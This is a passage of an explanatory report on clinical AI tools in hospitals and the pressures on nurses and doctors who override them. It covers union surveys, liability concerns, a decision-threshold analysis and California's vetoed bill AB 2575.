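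Some of the nurses' stress probably comes from the pace of the work. They said they once had about ten minutes after a call to finish their notes or recover from a difficult conversation, but now usually get 30 seconds or less when the lines are busy. Raquel Alvarez Sanchez, who also represents nurses for the union, said she had not seen anyone fired for long calls, but feared the pressure would lead some to quit or retire early.

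Kaiser also tested an AI tool that rated nurses' empathy and tone of voice, from summer to November 2024. Nurses organised a petition in response. One nurse said the tool did not understand the job and often graded nurses wrongly. Such a tool rates the nurse and gives her no recommendation to override, so if she thinks it is wrong, she can only complain or change how she speaks to patients.

### What the surveys add

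Outside nursing, Virginia Doellgast of Cornell University and Sean O'Brady of McMaster University surveyed call-centre workers in four developed countries in 2023. According to The Markup, nearly half the respondents said AI tools made their jobs more stressful. Where employers used AI to manage or monitor staff, workers had less time between calls and were more likely to feel emotionally drained. An earlier study by the same researchers linked performance monitoring to emotional exhaustion.

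These results fit the wider research on monitoring and stress, but they do not show that recording overrides exhausts people. Employers who monitor closely may also leave less time between calls, and either the monitoring or the shorter breaks could tire workers out. Call-centre work also varies widely, and Doellgast thinks constant surveillance adds to stress particularly for workers who handle complex and emotional problems, which would include nurses talking to suicidal patients.

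National Nurses United, the largest US union of registered nurses, surveyed 1,042 nurses and asked more directly about disagreement with software. In the results, reported in 2023, 24% (about 250 nurses) said AI had prompted them to make choices about care or staffing that they believed were not in patients' best interests. Becker's Hospital Review gives the breakdown for this group.

| Could the nurse override the AI? | Share of the group | Approximate number of nurses |
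|---|---|---|
| Yes | 17% | 43 |
| Only with permission from a doctor or supervisor | 34% | 85 |
| No | 31% | 78 |

Among nurses who had faced what they considered a bad recommendation, those who could not override it on their own outnumbered those who could by almost four to one and made up about 16% of everyone surveyed.

In the union's 2024 survey of more than 2,000 nurses, half said their employer used algorithms to analyse health records. Two-thirds said their own assessment had at some point differed from a computer's prediction, and six in ten did not trust their employer to put patient safety first when using AI.

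The union campaigns for limits on AI in hospitals, and its Californian affiliate co-sponsored a bill to protect nurses who override it. Nurses with bad experiences may also have been more likely to answer. Even if the two-thirds figure were exact, it would not be alarming. In the sepsis example above, 95 of 135 alerts were false, so a nurse who never disagreed with the software would be more worrying. The answers about permission are more revealing because they concern the rules nurses believe they work under. But the union asked about disagreement and trust, so the answers don't measure how much stress an override causes.

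### Control over treatment and control over evaluation

Doctors seem less worried than nurses, at least in a small German study by Grosser. Its seven hospital physicians had all used an AI tool for choosing antibiotics. Most did not expect to lose clinical autonomy, and one said, "I'm not worried about a loss of autonomy." All seven expected AI to save time and thought physicians should remain the decision-makers.

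The seven interviewees had used a real antibiotic tool, so their views are more useful than reactions to an imaginary one. But they came from only two hospitals, six were men, and half of the interviews lasted no more than 21 minutes. They also switched between talking about the antibiotic tool and talking about AI systems they had never used.

The interviews are based on a model of autonomy with seven parts. The four clinical parts are control over which patients to accept, over diagnosis and treatment, over the evaluation of care, and over other professionals. The other three are the choice of specialty and location, control over earnings, and control over the kind and amount of work.

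All the harms the physicians mentioned concerned diagnosis and treatment. Some feared that colleagues would stop reasoning for themselves, or that hospitals and insurers would press doctors to follow AI to save money. All the benefits they mentioned concerned workload. The physicians touched on being evaluated only when some argued that they should keep responsibility for decisions because they are legally accountable for them. The study therefore provides almost no evidence about how physicians would react if a superior reviewed their overrides.

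This distinction helps to explain why the German physicians' optimism can be consistent with the American nurses' complaints.

| Account | Control over treatment | Control over evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Beebe, on UC Davis | Only a doctor could approve an override | She could face discipline if wrong |
| UC Davis, on its own rules | Nurses should use their judgment and contact the doctor | It disciplines nurses only for blatant breaches of standards |
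| Vue, on Kaiser | Nurses could go against the software | Some got lower scores for doing so |
| German physicians | Most expected to keep it | Legal accountability was the only theme |

Hospitals often defend their tools by pointing out that clinicians make the final decision, which answers only concerns about treatment.

The model was designed for physicians, and it counts control over other professionals as part of their autonomy. A rule that sends every override by a nurse to a doctor therefore reduces nurses' discretion but maintains or increases doctors' discretion. A hospital that surveyed only its doctors could wrongly conclude that an AI tool had not reduced anyone's autonomy.

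Some software may give nurses more influence. A team at Columbia University developed a tool called Concern, which estimates a patient's risk from how, and how often, nurses check on them. Nurses tend to check on patients more often, and write notes such as "seems off", before the patients get worse. According to Becker's Hospital Review, early results suggested that Concern could warn of deterioration 5 to 26 hours earlier than traditional methods. A warning prompts nurses to work out what is wrong but includes no instructions. Patricia Dykes, a research director at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, which uses the tool, said early warning systems can increase nurses' autonomy.

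Nurses at the hospital were hesitant at first, and its leaders assured them that Concern was meant to support their judgment. That assurance matters because managers could use the same data against them. If managers ranked nurses by how often they checked on patients, nurses might make extra visits to improve their figures, and Concern would then wrongly count those visits as signs of worry.

UC Davis had another disagreement over BioButton, a chest sensor that tracked patients' vital signs, which it introduced in Beebe's unit in 2023. Beebe found the alerts vague and felt that hospital leaders saw nurses who asked questions as resistant to technology. After about a year, the hospital decided not to adopt the device because its alerts had no clear advantage over existing monitoring. Beebe, who also represents nurses for the union, said nurses were noticing problems in the sickest patients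 much sooner than the device detected them. If that is right, a high rate of overriding or ignoring the alerts would have been a sign of a poor tool.

### What doctors ask lawyers about AI

Liability, the legal responsibility to compensate someone for harm, gives clinicians a reason to care about a decision log even if their manager never reads it, because a patient's lawyer might read it.

Doctors' calls for legal advice give some idea of what worries them. Mostafapour (2026), in *Legal and Ethical Challenges in Integrating AI Into Clinical Practice*, analysed questions to the Canadian Medical Protective Association, which provides legal help to about 95% of the country's practising physicians. From March 2023 to February 2025 the association recorded 12,135 advice cases. Of these, 46 were about AI, including 40 from family doctors.

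Most of the doctors' questions were about administrative uses of AI, especially AI scribes, which listen to an appointment and draft the notes. Doctors asked whether they needed patients' consent, where companies stored the data, and who would be responsible for errors. Some feared negligence claims or complaints to their licensing bodies. Mostafapour describes no case of a doctor asking about having overridden a diagnostic recommendation.

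The study is good evidence that some doctors worry about liability when they use AI, but not that this worry makes them agree with the AI. Perhaps few of the callers had diagnostic tools to disagree with. The association's advisers wrote the records as summaries without the callers' own words, so the records may have missed how anxious the callers were.

A few of the doctors' questions are relevant to decision logs. Some asked whether draft recordings and documents kept outside the official patient record still counted as part of it, and whether they would have to hand them over on request. Doctors who ask this about an AI scribe's drafts might well ask the same about a list of recommendations they rejected.

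The legal significance of an override may also change. Surgeons quoted in Medical Economics (2025) did not regard AI as part of the standard of care, the level of care that the law expects of a competent clinician, but many expected it to become so. At present, a patient who sues over an override would have to show that the doctor's care was poor, not just that the doctor rejected the AI's advice. If following a tool became normal practice, a logged override could be much more damaging to the doctor.

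Most of the surgeons also doubted that manufacturers would bear much liability unless a product had a clear defect. They thought patients should know when AI is used, particularly if following or rejecting its advice could change the outcome. Patients would then also evaluate the doctor's decisions, and a doctor might have to explain an override to them before anything had gone wrong.

### When following and overriding both carry blame

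Assemblymember Liz Ortega, who wrote the California bill on overrides, said in Capitol Weekly's *AB 2575* that health workers face a "double bind". They may be blamed if they follow a tool that is wrong, and they risk retaliation if they override it. How this affects their decisions depends on which mistake has worse consequences for them.

A nurse can weigh the two mistakes as a bail judge does in McLaughlin and Spiess's model. If *c* is the harm from acting on a false alert and *m* the harm from ignoring a true one, she should act when the chance of sepsis is above

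*c* ÷ (*c* + *m*).

Suppose ignoring a true alert does 50 units of harm. A needless blood test does one unit, and a needless treatment with serious side effects does 20. The table shows how high the chance of sepsis must be before the nurse acts.

| What the nurse takes into account | Blood test | Risky treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to the patient only | 2% | 29% |
| Harm to the patient, plus blame that doubles the cost of ignoring a true alert | 1% | 17% |
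| Harm to the patient, plus blame that doubles the cost of both mistakes | 2% | 29% |

Blame for overrides hardly matters when the protocol calls only for a blood test, because testing is sensible even when the risk of sepsis is very low. It matters more when the protocol calls for the risky treatment, because a patient with a 20% chance of sepsis would now be treated even though treatment does more expected harm (0.8 × 20 = 16) than withholding it (0.2 × 50 = 10). Hospitals that want to protect good overrides should therefore worry most about alerts that lead directly to treatment, as Hart's did.

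In the last row, the nurse makes the same decisions as someone who thinks only of the patient, because the blame for both mistakes rises in proportion. But each mistake is now twice as bad for her, so she could be under far more strain without any change in her agreement rate. A hospital that looked for the effects of blame only in its decision log would find none.

Experiments on blame do not settle whether a clinician risks more by following a bad recommendation or by overriding a good one. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl found that people can avoid blame by relying on machines, which would favour following the tool. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility* argues that blame shifts towards the human, which would make following a bad recommendation less safe. Neither result shows how a hospital or a court would treat a particular override.

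### California's vetoed protection for overrides

Ortega's bill, AB 2575, would have given health workers some protection against both kinds of blame. The June 2026 text, California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2575* (2026), has two main protections:

- Employers could not retaliate against workers who provide direct patient care, or discriminate against them, based solely on their having overridden or relied on clinical software. Workers could complain to the state's Labor Commissioner.
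- Companies that developed, selected or deployed the software could not escape liability by arguing that a clinician's failure to override it had broken the link between the software and the harm.

The second protection would have mattered most to clinicians who follow bad advice. Suppose a nurse follows a faulty recommendation and a patient is harmed. Without the bill, the developer could argue that it owes nothing because the nurse should have stopped the error. The bill would have barred that defense but still let the developer present evidence that the nurse was partly at fault. A court might then hold the nurse responsible for 20% of the harm and the companies for the rest.

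The June text would also have required hospitals to give staff, on request, a list of their clinical software with information about its risks and performance. By late August, the official title in LegiScan's *CA AB2575* (2026) no longer mentioned the part of state law this duty belonged to. An April version, described in Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), went further, requiring written notices to everyone who used the software.

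Hospitals objected mainly to the ban on retaliation. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* says the bill would have prevented a hospital from taking action against a worker who overrode the software, even when a patient came to harm. Ortega replied that clinicians would still have had to meet the standard of care.

The bill's June text mostly supports Ortega, because it protects workers only from punishment based "solely" on the override and does not change their duty to provide proper care. A hospital could still discipline a nurse for failing to examine a patient before dismissing a sepsis alert. But it would have to show that this was its real reason, and some hospitals might avoid justified discipline for fear of a complaint. The bill also does not define retaliation, so it is unclear whether it would have covered a lower monthly score like those Vue described.

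Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), he objected that the Labor Commissioner would have to decide questions about clinical standards outside the office's expertise. This is a serious practical problem because judging whether a hospital punished a nurse for overriding the software or for poor care may require medical knowledge. He did not discuss the liability clause in his veto message. In 2022 he had also vetoed the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 858* (2022), which covered health technology, clinical guidelines and workers' rights.

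Newsom's veto left existing protections in place, and he signed a related bill, AB 1979, the same day. That law requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgment when software informs care. It also bars AI from independently doing work legally reserved for licensed professionals. National Nurses United therefore went too far when it said, according to Targeted News Service, that the veto gave hospitals "a green light" to discipline nurses who override unsafe AI.

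AB 1979 strengthens clinicians' control over treatment more clearly than their control over how they are evaluated. Nonalgorithmic points out that leaving the judgment with clinicians does not settle what happens to them when they resist a system that their employer has bought and encouraged everyone to use. A hospital might argue that it had taken reasonable steps because nurses could override every alert, while still counting the overrides in their appraisals.

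Another new law limits how employers can use such a count. *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes it as a ban on relying only on AI to discipline or dismiss someone. A hospital could not let an AI system alone decide to dismiss nurses who override too many alerts, but a manager could still read the log and make that decision.

Even if AB 2575 had become law, it might have changed nurses' behaviour only a little. It would have made formal punishment riskier for employers, but an override would still have taken time and could have annoyed a senior colleague. A nurse in Beebe's position would probably still have had to call a doctor, though she might have been more willing to do so if she was less afraid of being wrong.
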